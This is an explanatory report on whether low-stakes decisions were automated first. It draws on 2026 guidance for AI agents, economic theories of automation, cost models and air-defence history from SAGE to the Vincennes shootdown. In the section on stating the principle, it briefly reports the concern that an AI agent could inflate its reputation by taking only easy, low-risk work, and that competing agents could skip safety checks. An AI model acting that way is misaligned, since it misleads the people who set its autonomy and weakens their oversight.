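# Which decisions were automated first, and whether low stakes explain the order

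## The stakes-first principle and what counts as automating a decision

Automating a decision means letting a machine make, or help make, a choice that a person used to make. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. Thermostats decide when to run a boiler, banks' computers decide which card payments to let through, and some air-defence systems can decide when to fire. In the 2020s organisations began handing decisions to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots). These agents can plan and then act, for instance by sending an email or changing a database. The question of which decisions to automate first is an old one, but AI agents have made it more urgent.

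Guidance published in 2026 repeatedly recommends starting with decisions where a mistake does little harm and someone can easily check and undo the result, then moving to weightier decisions as experience builds up. In this report, that advice is called the stakes-first principle. Historical records from defence, industry, logistics, finance, advertising and public administration bear on whether machines took over decisions in that order and, where they did, whether low stakes were the reason.

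### How its proponents state it

The most official statement of the stakes-first principle comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They tell organisations to start with "clearly defined low risk tasks" and to widen an agent's access and independence in stages (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). They rank reversibility above efficiency gains. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact.

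*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes tasks by eleven characteristics, including criticality (how bad failure would be), verifiability and reversibility. It treats executing a trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible, and recommends stricter limits on them than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. An agent doing routine, reversible work can have standing permission. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only for the length of one task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. The paper also says verifiability depends partly on how the work is designed, so if nobody can check a task's result, the delegator should split the task into smaller pieces until someone can check each one.

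Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works out a rule for software security. Five criteria set a ceiling on how much a machine may do alone:

- consequence, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong;
- reversibility, whether and how quickly someone can undo it;
- time-criticality, the time available compared with the time a competent reviewer needs;
- verifiability, whether a check exists that is independent of the acting model;
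- adversarial exposure, whether an attacker can shape the inputs.

Ghanem ranks reversibility highest, because it "converts an error into a cost". Full autonomy requires a fast automatic undo, low consequence, a good independent check and little exposure, which a job like removing duplicate security alerts can satisfy. This version of the advice already allows for speed. When an action is needed before a reviewer could finish, a person can't approve each one, so the remaining options are to let the machine act within limits that a person set beforehand or to leave the action unautomated.

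*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI systems, turns the principle into a lookup table. On a well-structured, easily checked task where the system has a mature record, it gets tier 4, the highest autonomy in the table, if errors have only minor consequences. If errors have legal, financial or safety consequences, it gets tier 2, however good the record. Anthropic similarly writes in its guidance for its Claude models that people should extend autonomy by type of situation and level of risk as they gain experience.

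Starting small therefore has two purposes, to limit the damage while the system is unfamiliar and to collect evidence about it. It serves the second purpose less reliably. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. The *HAIF* table guards against this by keeping a separate record for each type of task, but then a thousand flawless password resets are not evidence of whether the system should touch a production server. The ladder in *HAIF* covers only the move from less to more autonomy within one task, while people who recommend starting small often seem to also mean moving from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones.

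### Advice and prediction

The stakes-first principle is advice to automate low-stakes decisions first. People can easily confuse it with the factual claim that adoption follows this order by itself because sensible people try new machines where little can go wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues give arguments for and against that claim. High-consequence tasks need close monitoring, which costs money and may make a machine more expensive than a human. That would produce a stakes-first order without anyone intending it. But they also expect agents competing on price and speed to skip expensive safety checks, and they want mandatory verification for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. A firm has much more reason to wait before automating grave decisions if it bears the losses from its machine's mistakes than if those losses fall on customers or benefit claimants.

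Dating decisions and comparing their stakes can test the factual claim directly, but the advice only indirectly, since people may have ignored good advice. If an industry automated its gravest decisions first and then suffered a string of disasters, that would count against the factual claim and in favour of the advice. The advice would look weaker if a run of grave decisions had been automated early and turned out no worse than the rest, or if cautious starts had taught operators nothing that was useful later.

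### One declined payment

A shopper taps a card at a supermarket, and the bank's computer declines the payment as suspected fraud. This example illustrates most of the terms used here.

*Stakes* are the loss caused by one wrong decision, whoever bears it. If a computer wrongly declines a shopper's card, the shopper is embarrassed and the shop may lose a sale. The loss is greater if the shopper needed the card to buy a ticket for the last train home. If the computer approves a thief's payment, someone loses the price of the goods.

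*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a given decision was right. The transaction record usually isn't enough to tell whether a card transaction was fraudulent, but a text message asking the cardholder "was this you?" usually settles it within a minute.

*Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the decision. The shopper can easily reverse the decline by confirming the payment and tapping again, but has still missed the train. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that changes become hard to reverse once they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A payment wrongly let through is hard to reverse for this reason, since the thief has left with the goods.

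*Outcome feedback* means data on how past decisions turned out, which people can use to improve later ones. It differs from verifiability. The bank may be unable to tell whether a particular payment is fraudulent, but cardholders will dispute most of last month's fraudulent payments, which gives the bank many settled cases to learn from. These cases are a skewed sample, because cardholders can't dispute a payment that the computer stopped.

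The rival explanations below use two more terms. *Specifiability* is how fully people can write a decision down as explicit rules, such as "decline a second payment from another continent within the hour", rather than rely on an experienced clerk's hunch. The *decision window* is the time between learning that a decision is needed and the moment when it would come too late, which here is the few seconds the terminal waits.

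### Who settles the matter

*Decision authority* comes in three grades. In an *advisory system*, the computer flags the payment and a bank employee decides whether to decline it. In *human-supervised automation*, the computer declines the payment unless an employee monitoring it steps in. At the highest grade, the computer acts alone and nobody reviews the decision unless the shopper complains.

Published scales divide automation into more levels, five in Ghanem and four in IMDA. Both include an arrangement in which the machine prepares an action and a person approves it each time. This arrangement belongs with advisory systems because nothing happens without the person's approval.

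Suppose an employee must clear 800 flagged payments in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 36 seconds for each. Every time the screen recommends "decline", the employee clicks to accept the recommendation. The computer is making the decision, even though the organisation chart assigns it to the employee.

People can drift into this through *automation bias*, which the Singapore digital ministry (MDDI) announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests for approval have the same effect, and that the reviewer can end up in the process "merely to absorb liability". It can also happen without bias or fatigue. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker who chooses how much to delegate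 and how hard to check, while the employer judges only outcomes. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to check lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally over-delegate and check less even where the AI raises the basic success rate. This is a mathematical result and doesn't show how common such workers are.

Ghanem's practical test is that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. The error rate matters because a reviewer would be right never to override a perfect machine. The test is difficult to apply to historical cases because override logs tend to be lost sooner than rulebooks. Where the logs do survive, they are a better guide than the rulebooks, and a system whose reviewers always accept its choice belongs with systems that act alone.

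### What else could explain the order

Low stakes make automating a decision less frightening, but they give people little reason to spend money on it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) illustrate this incidentally in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*. They would rule out an agent wherever actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or where nobody can verify the outcome. Yet in their two worked examples, an agent that helps to coordinate hospital discharges, with a clinician signing off, passes, while one that reviews computer code at little risk to anyone fails because a simpler program would do. The examples are hypothetical, and the criteria come from consultation with two senior practitioners, so they only show how the reasoning works.

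Each rival explanation is based on something that would make people want the machine. Speed predicts that machines come first where people have too little time to decide, and volume predicts that they come first where there are more decisions than staff can make. Cost predicts that they come first where they save the most in wages, fuel or materials. Specifiability predicts that they come first for decisions people can already write down as rules, and outcome feedback predicts that they come first where past cases supply plenty of data to learn from. Verifiability is part of the stakes-first principle, but it can also be a separate predictor.

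These explanations often fit the same decision. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, introduced an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Password resets, access requests and status enquiries, 60% of the total, went to the agent with a fortnightly audit. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. This is a model application of the stakes-first principle, but password resets are also frequent and easy to write down as rules, and retiring the old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Someone who had not seen the scores could just as confidently attribute the choice to volume, specifiability or cost.

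Decisions for which the explanations predict different results are more informative. *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a paper from Spotify by Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), recommends handing a choice to an agent when the user can spell out what they want, a machine can check the result and a mistake would do little harm. In its table of examples, choosing what to watch tonight has low stakes but stays mostly with the human, while picking a family's health insurance has high stakes but gets a medium to high degree of delegation. These ratings are the paper's own judgements rather than records of what people do. Still, they imply that low stakes are not enough to justify delegation when a person cannot say in advance what a good choice would be.

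A clean test of the effect of stakes would compare decisions that differ only in their stakes, but the historical record contains no such pairs. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests AI models on when to act and when to ask first, has 48 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ in only one feature, which in twelve pairs is how serious a mistake would be.

### Reading the historical record

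Many low-stakes decisions can together produce a large loss. Suppose a bank handles ten million card payments a day and wrongly declines one in a thousand, at an average loss of £5. The losses come to £50,000 a day, or about £18 million a year. A loan committee that decides 200 applications a year and gets one in twenty wrong, at a loss of £100,000 each time, costs £1 million a year. By the definition above, the card payment is the low-stakes decision, yet automating it exposes people to the larger total loss. A faulty rule also affects everyone it covers until somebody changes it. Adopting the rule is therefore a high-stakes decision itself, and people usually make it.

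Rating a tool only by its own task can also put the stakes far too low if the tool is connected to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool connected to it inherits the agent's privileges and can then alter contracts and approve payments.

The date a decision was automated also depends on what counts as automation. A bank might first use a computer to list suspicious accounts for its clerks, and only years later let it decline a payment at the till. Either year could count as the start. The choice can determine the result of the comparison, because counting advisory systems gives medicine and other high-stakes fields earlier dates, while counting only machines that act alone gives them later dates or excludes them. A fair comparison uses the same level of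 machine authority in every field. An early advisory system in a hospital does not by itself contradict the stakes-first principle, since most versions of the principle allow machines to advise on high-stakes decisions long before they may act on them.

Companies publicise their successes and governments investigate disasters, but few people document a payroll program that runs for thirty years without trouble. The missing cases are probably dull, harmless and often early, so the surviving record makes automation look less stakes-first than it was. Counting low-stakes examples can mislead in the opposite direction. Most decisions are minor, so most early cases would have been minor even if people had chosen what to automate at random. The count therefore proves little without knowing what share of all the decisions available at the time were low-stakes, and nobody has a list of those decisions.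 Better evidence comes from organisations that recorded why they automated a particular decision, and from those that could have started with either a low-stakes decision or a high-stakes one.

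## Theories of which decisions get automated first

Economists and computer scientists have several theories about which work machines take over first. Most focus on what machines can do and what they cost rather than on low stakes. Some still predict roughly the same order as the stakes-first principle, because low-stakes decisions are often repetitive and easy to write down as rules.

### Decisions that fit a procedure

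In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, divided decisions into programmed and non-programmed ones. Gorry and Morton quote his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". An organisation may lack a procedure because the problem has never come up, because it is hard to define, or because it is "so important that it deserves a custom-tailored treatment".

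Stakes are therefore part of Simon's definition, so his theory overlaps with the stakes-first principle. The two differ when a decision has high stakes but follows a rule that is easy to write down. Shutting down an overheating boiler is consequential, yet an engineer can write the rule in one line. In Simon's sense, this decision is more programmed because its procedure is clear, but less programmed because it is important.

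Gorry and Morton renamed the two types "structured" and "unstructured" to emphasize the problem rather than the computer. They call a problem fully structured if people can specify rules for noticing that a decision is needed, working out the options and choosing between them. Their example is a simple case of stock control. When stock falls below a set level, the computer uses a formula to work out how much to order and places the order. This works if the company knows its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately. Whether a problem is structured doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so a hospital could use the same formula for paperclips and for blood if it could predict its use of both equally well.

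In another essay from 1960, Simon considered whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, takes from it the idea that people and machines should each do what they are relatively better at. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and walking to where these abilities are needed. Clearing tables in a café takes all of these, although a mistake would break a cup at most. On this theory, people keep a lot of low-stakes work while machines take over higher-stakes work that is better defined.

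The early history of business computing fits Simon's account. Klahr and Leavitt wrote in the mid-1960s, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, that managers bought the first computers to do known work faster, more accurately and more cheaply. From about 1955, companies also began to program inventory control and production scheduling, which had partly relied on judgement. Top managers' jobs had hardly changed by the time Klahr and Leavitt wrote. But this order fits the stakes-first principle about as well, since decisions at the top of a company tend to have higher stakes and be harder to define. Payroll, a typical early use, may not count as an automated decision, because Gorry and Morton class it as information handling that involves no decision.

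*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic was not, because drivers couldn't explain what they did fully enough for anyone to program it. In the paper's economic model, computers can replace workers in routine tasks and make workers in non-routine tasks more productive. As computers get cheaper, the industries with the most routine work should buy the most of them and cut that work the most.

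Autor and colleagues tested this on American data from 1960 to 1998, combining official job descriptions with census and survey records. From the 1970s people did less routine work, and the shift was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. The shift was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, then accelerated in each later decade. It also appeared among workers with the same level of education, so a better-educated workforce can't be the main explanation. This is good evidence that computers replaced routine work first. However, the data only cover the tasks left to workers, not how serious a mistake in those tasks would be. If routine work was also mostly low-stakes, the same data would fit the theory that low-stakes work was automated first.

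The two theories do disagree about one task that Autor and colleagues list as non-routine, reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Misreading a cheque usually does little harm and someone can correct it later, so the stakes-first principle implies that this task would be automated early. Under the routine-task theory, it would have to wait until engineers found a way to read handwriting without explicit rules.

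Companies can also make a task easier to specify. Autor and colleagues cite Simon's observation that controlling the environment can replace flexibility in the machine. A cart that could not navigate a street can follow a line painted on a factory floor. Clear rules at the time a machine arrived are therefore weak evidence that a company bought it because of the rules. The company may have wanted the machine first and rearranged the work to suit it.

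### Tasks a machine can practise

Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability*, a blog post from November 2025, that AI changes which tasks are easiest to automate. Traditional software easily automates tasks whose rules people can specify. Modern AI systems learn many tasks for which nobody has written down the rules, and they easily automate those whose results people can verify. Developers set an objective, and training searches for a neural network that meets it. This works best if the system can practise, which means it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each one.

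The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), puts the idea more strongly. Wei's "law" is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
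- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, rather than only passed or failed.

One theory is that tasks get automated earlier when their results are easier to verify. How serious a mistake would be is not one of its criteria. A Sudoku solution is easy to check, while it would take years to find out whether a new diet was healthy. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for instance by writing tests that a computer program must pass.

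Karpathy and Wei use verifiability mainly to mean that a program's attempts can be scored during training, whereas in the stakes-first principle it means that someone can check a machine's decisions once it is in use. A program learning to land an aircraft can crash ten thousand times in a simulator and get a score each time, even though a crash with passengers on board can't be undone. Their theory therefore allows grave decisions to be automated early if a good simulator exists, and it predicts slow progress on harmless tasks where people disagree about quality, such as writing a wedding speech. Many organisations have no simulator and must learn from records of past decisions. Outcome data from advertising, fraud detection and credit offer a better test of how the theory applies to them.

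Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so most solved benchmarks would test easily verified tasks even if verifiability made no difference to how hard a task was. A theory of what AI can learn also explains only part of what people automate, because a company may have no reason to buy an AI for a task it can do, such as solving Sudokus.

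### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time until the true result is known. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture-capital investment. More experienced people can judge sooner, but they also charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, expert checking becomes more expensive.

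Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones by whether automating them costs less than a worker's wage, and whether verifying the work costs less than the most anyone will pay for verification. Tasks that meet both conditions are in the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone". The other two zones contain tasks that are still too expensive to automate.

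Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI because people can check them in seconds. This is plausible, but they don't test it against other explanations. Mistakes in a chat or a picture also tend to do little harm, and the internet supplied enormous amounts of text, images and code to train on.

The formal model doesn't quite imply this order either. In it, firms deploy AI wherever it is cheaper than a worker, and the cost of checking determines only how much of the output anyone verifies. Easily checked tasks would reliably be automated first only if firms refused to deploy AI whose work they couldn't check. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to deploy it anyway as AI agents take on longer and more important tasks.

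### Trusting a machine with some decisions but not others

Ranking decisions by stakes does not settle how many kinds of decision a machine should handle. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why this matters by comparing willingness to hand over any decision that might arise with willingness to hand over a limited set. Its results concern when people should delegate rather than when they do.

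If a person and a machine want the same things, the person should hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts the machine's beliefs, according to a theorem that Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the machine expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Once she knows what the machine believes and wants, she must agree with its preferences between any two actions. The proof assumes that the person and the machine always maximise expected value and that the range of possible actions is rich enough.

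A limited set of decisions requires much less. In one example, a person thinks the chance of rain is 50% and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at an unknown price. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%, but she thinks the adviser is far too timid. She is sure it will rain if the adviser says 60%, and that it won't if the adviser says 40%.

She should let the adviser decide whatever the price. At 50 cents, the adviser will buy the bet only if it is going to rain. At 90 cents, the adviser will always refuse. She would also have refused without the adviser's opinion, so delegating leaves her no worse off, even though she would want to buy if she heard the adviser say 60%. She can therefore rationally delegate every bet of this type to someone whose judgement she partly rejects.

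This supports starting with a narrow type of decision, though not necessarily a low-stakes one. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people let financial advisers manage their investments despite a conflict of interest over fees, because the advisers' competence outweighs it. But they also note that trial and error becomes less useful for learning whom to trust as the stakes rise, which is a reason to automate low-stakes decisions first when nobody yet knows how good the machine is.

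### A simple adoption rule

Computers may be able to make some decisions that nobody will pay to automate. In 1959, RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* predicted that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that recent research has similarly shifted its focus from what AI could do to when using it pays.

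Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, propose that a firm assigns a task to AI when computing, human review and correction together cost no more than having a person do the task. If the firm must also pay to integrate the system, the savings over time have to cover that cost. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the use of language models in IT and security work, similarly finds that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter more than the language model's price.

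Both models hold the quality of the final output at the human level, so the machine's extra mistakes cost time and money to fix but do no further damage. Stakes matter most when mistakes get through. The following rule, which is this report's own illustration, includes them:

**yearly gain = N[(c_h − c_m) + d − (p_m − p_h)L − v] − F**

- N is the number of decisions a year.
- c_h and c_m are what one decision costs when a human or a machine makes it.
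- d is the gain from deciding sooner.
- p_m and p_h are the machine's and the human's error rates.
- L is the loss per error, which is the stakes.
- v is the cost of checking one machine decision.
- F is the yearly cost of the system.

Suppose a charity is considering software to approve staff expense claims (case A), and a payments company is considering a system to release large business transfers (case B). The figures are invented.

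| | A: expense claims | B: business transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Saving per decision (c_h − c_m) | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Gain from deciding sooner (d) | $0 | $2.00 |
| Machine's extra error rate (p_m − p_h) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Loss per error (L) | $10 | $100,000 |
| Extra error cost per decision | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Checking cost (v) | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Net gain per decision | $4.40 | $1.49 |
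| Yearly cost of the system (F) | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly gain | −$95,600 | $990,000 |

The payments company automates first, although one of its errors costs 10,000 times as much as one of the charity's. The charity has too few claims, and would need about 22,700 a year to break even. Making its errors harmless would save it only $100 a year. The payments company would lose about $1 million a year without the $2 gain from deciding sooner. Other figures would reverse the order, so the example shows only that high-stakes decisions can come first for ordinary commercial reasons, not how often they do.

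In the rule, the effect of L depends on the difference between the two error rates. If the machine makes more errors than people and everything else is equal, higher stakes weaken the case for automation, so low-stakes decisions are automated first. If the machine and people are equally accurate, stakes make no difference.

The other theories fit the same rule. Clear rules make a system cheaper to build and less likely to err. Good data on past results lower the machine's error rate over time. Checks add to v but catch some mistakes, and reversibility reduces L because someone can undo part of the damage. The fixed cost F can also affect which decisions a company automates next, since it can often extend an existing system cheaply to similar decisions, whatever their stakes.

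The payments company would have trouble measuring its machine's error rate. If the machine made two extra errors per 100,000 transfers instead of one, the yearly gain of $990,000 would become a loss of $10,000. A trial of 1,000 transfers would almost certainly show no extra errors in either case. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution when stakes are high, but practising on expense claims wouldn't help much. The company would learn more by running the machine as an advisory system on real transfers for a long time.

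### When people are too slow, and when others pay

Under this rule, a late decision counts as an error. If people can't act in time, as in some forms of missile defence, their error rate can be far higher than the machine's, and higher stakes then strengthen the case for automation. Suppose people fail 90% of the time and the machine fails 20% of the time. Handing a decision to the machine reduces the expected loss by 70% of the cost of an error, which is $700,000 if an error costs $1 million and $70 million if it costs $100 million.

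This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A machine fast enough to act in time may also act when it should have done nothing, which can be much worse than missing a chance to act. A fuller rule would give the two kinds of error separate rates and losses, so the machine's advantage would depend on how many missed chances it prevented and how many false alarms it acted on.

The rule also gives a different result if somebody else pays for the mistakes, because an organisation deciding whether to buy a machine may count only its own losses. Suppose the payments company's machine makes three extra errors per 100,000 transfers, and customers bear 90% of the losses. The machine costs about $1 million a year more than it brings in when everyone's losses are counted, but the company buys it because its own gain is $1.69 million.

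Such a company also has less reason to check the machine's work. A check that costs 50 cents and prevents $1 of expected losses is worth making overall, but it saves the company only 10 cents. Catalini and colleagues say that unverified deployment can therefore become "privately rational". They recommend making firms liable for more of the harm, which would give them reason to spend more on checks. But if liability or public anger makes a machine's mistake cost a company more than the same mistake by an employee, the company may keep a grave decision with people even after the machine has become more accurate.

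## Air and missile defence in design papers and accident reports

The US Air Force made computers central to air defence in 1958, only a few years after companies began to program stock control. An air defence crew can kill everyone on board by firing at the wrong aircraft, or lose a ship or a city by holding its fire. If people had automated decisions in order from lowest stakes to highest, air defence would have come late.

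### How SAGE divided the work

The Air Force's network, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), watched for Soviet bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped to design the system, describe it in *Sage*. Each of about thirty centres covered one region of the United States and had a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. More than a hundred Air Force personnel worked alongside each computer.

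The computer combined reports from many radars into one map, calculated each aircraft's position and speed, predicted where an interceptor could meet it and sent guidance orders to the weapon. Every two and a half seconds it also produced about 200 different displays for the operators. Officers used these to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, which weapons to use and whether to commit them. Everett and colleagues left these decisions to people because they thought people would judge better than the computer. They also thought operators could recognise certain patterns faster than any computer of the time.

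This division partly fits the stakes-first principle, since officers kept the gravest decisions. Tracking errors were also easier to undo. The computer soon corrected most of them as it repeated its calculations with new data, whereas nobody could undo a missile strike. But speed and ease of specification explain the division at least as well. Guidance orders had to go out within seconds and engineers could write them as equations, while nobody had an equation for deciding whether an unexpected aircraft was an attacker or a lost airliner.

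Staff at the same centres took certain reports by telephone and entered them by keyboard or punched card, because an automatic link was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. A typing mistake would usually have done less harm than a wrong guidance order, yet the computer handled guidance while people still typed in reports. Within SAGE, low stakes were neither necessary nor sufficient for a task to be automated.

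Everett and colleagues describe how they intended to divide the work, and staff gave copies of the paper to visitors, so it is unlikely to discuss problems at length. It contains no count of how often officers corrected the computer or simply accepted what was on the screen.

### From steering weapons to firing them

Weapons that steer themselves are older than SAGE. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew had already chosen the ship. The BOMARC, an unmanned interceptor missile that joined SAGE in about 1959, worked similarly. SAGE guided it towards the target, and the missile's own radar took over for the final approach. An officer still decided to launch it, but a pilot could no longer look at the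 target and turn back.

The land mine is an exception to this gradual pattern. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine needs no further human decision once someone has activated it. A mistake can kill, and nobody can reverse it. If a mine counts as a machine making a decision, armies fully automated one of the gravest decisions long before they had computers, using a rule simple enough for a trip wire.

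Computers began to fire weapons as well as steer them when attacks became too fast. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces such weapons to fears in the 1970s that existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Lord Astor, answering for the British government in 2014, said a human still had to authorise Phalanx to release its weapons. Both descriptions can be true if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorisation, in which case one authorisation might cover a single shot or a whole night of operation.

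Aegis, a US Navy system begun in the 1970s, connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews can choose how much control to keep, from approving each engagement to letting the system fire automatically. The US Army's land-based Patriot, which entered service in 1984, offers a similar choice. Its operators must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it.

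Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the system's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and early studies found the mode's rules too crude for ambiguous cases. Upgrades from 1988 let Patriot attack short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, these engagements were too fast and complicated for people to handle each step.

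The automatic mode had existed for seven years by then, so technical feasibility alone can't explain when crews began to use it. The shorter decision window is a better explanation. Stakes may also have mattered, because a missile has no crew. Firing at one unnecessarily wastes an interceptor, but firing at an airliner kills its passengers. However, the system must first identify whether it is tracking a missile or an airliner.

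Scharre and Horowitz report that by 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that could choose and attack targets under human supervision. The count includes systems for ships, bases and armoured vehicles. All were meant to stop attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to approve every shot.

Offensive weapons can kill just as many people as defensive ones, but an attacker usually has more time to choose a target, and Scharre and Horowitz found that people nearly always did the choosing. Among weapons that search for targets in flight, the only operational exception they identified was Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. The United States had withdrawn a comparable anti-ship missile in the 1990s. If the gravity of killing had determined the order, defensive and offensive weapons should have been automated at about the same time. The comparison isn't perfect,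 since defensive weapons mostly shoot at missiles and have a crew nearby who can switch them off.

### Distance divided by speed

The decision window in air defence is partly a matter of arithmetic:

**decision window = (distance at detection − distance at which the crew must fire) ÷ closing speed**

The crew must fire while the target is still some distance away because the interceptor needs time to reach it. The following figures are invented, although the aircraft's speed is close to an airliner's. The missiles fly low, so the ship's radar can't detect them until they come over the horizon.

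| | Aircraft | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 30 miles | 15 miles | 15 miles |
| Distance at which the crew must fire | 10 miles | 2 miles | 2 miles |
| Closing speed | 6 miles a minute | 10 miles a minute | 30 miles a minute |
| Decision window | 200 seconds | 78 seconds | 26 seconds |

Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds to identify a target and agree to fire. It has time to do this for the aircraft or the subsonic missile, but not for the supersonic one. If four subsonic missiles arrive together and the crew handles them one at a time, it needs 120 seconds but has only 78. The number of missiles can therefore make it impossible for the crew to approve every shot, even when it would have time to approve one.

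Better machines can also give people more time to decide. If an aircraft with its own radar spotted the supersonic missile at 30 miles and warned the ship, the time available would grow from 26 to 56 seconds, enough for the crew to make the decision themselves. When time is short, it may therefore be better to automate detection than firing.

### What the crew of the *Vincennes* decided

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had observed the jet for an hour, but the captain had decided not to fire. Bode and Watts describe how the US Navy then gave captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to use force. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the captain of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

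The *Vincennes* had Aegis, and its sensors collected accurate data, according to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose review is part of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when the captain fired, but one crew member had reported that it was losing altitude, and three others believed the same. The first of these reports came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire.

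Investigators could not fully explain the error. Bode and Watts point to how Aegis displayed information. The system had changed the airliner's track number without the captain knowing, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's altitude.

The crew had also labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter after picking up a military identification signal. Crowe thought the signal might have come from another aircraft, because an operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport instead of adjusting it as the airliner moved. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its makers had never claimed it could.

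Crowe judged that the captain had acted reasonably. The aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. But Crowe was not a detached judge. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the investigation's findings with his first public account, in which he wrongly said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

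Bode and Watts add that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data and chose not to fire. The *Sides* did not have Aegis but received the data through a data link. The captain's choice suggests that the data allowed a better decision, but comparing the two crews is unfair because the *Vincennes* was fighting gunboats at the time.

Aegis was working as an advisory system that day, and a person decided to fire. The disaster therefore counts against assuming that a grave decision is safe because a person makes it, but it is no evidence against letting a computer fire. A machine could have given the captain the correct altitude more reliably than the crew did, though it could not have identified who was in the aircraft.

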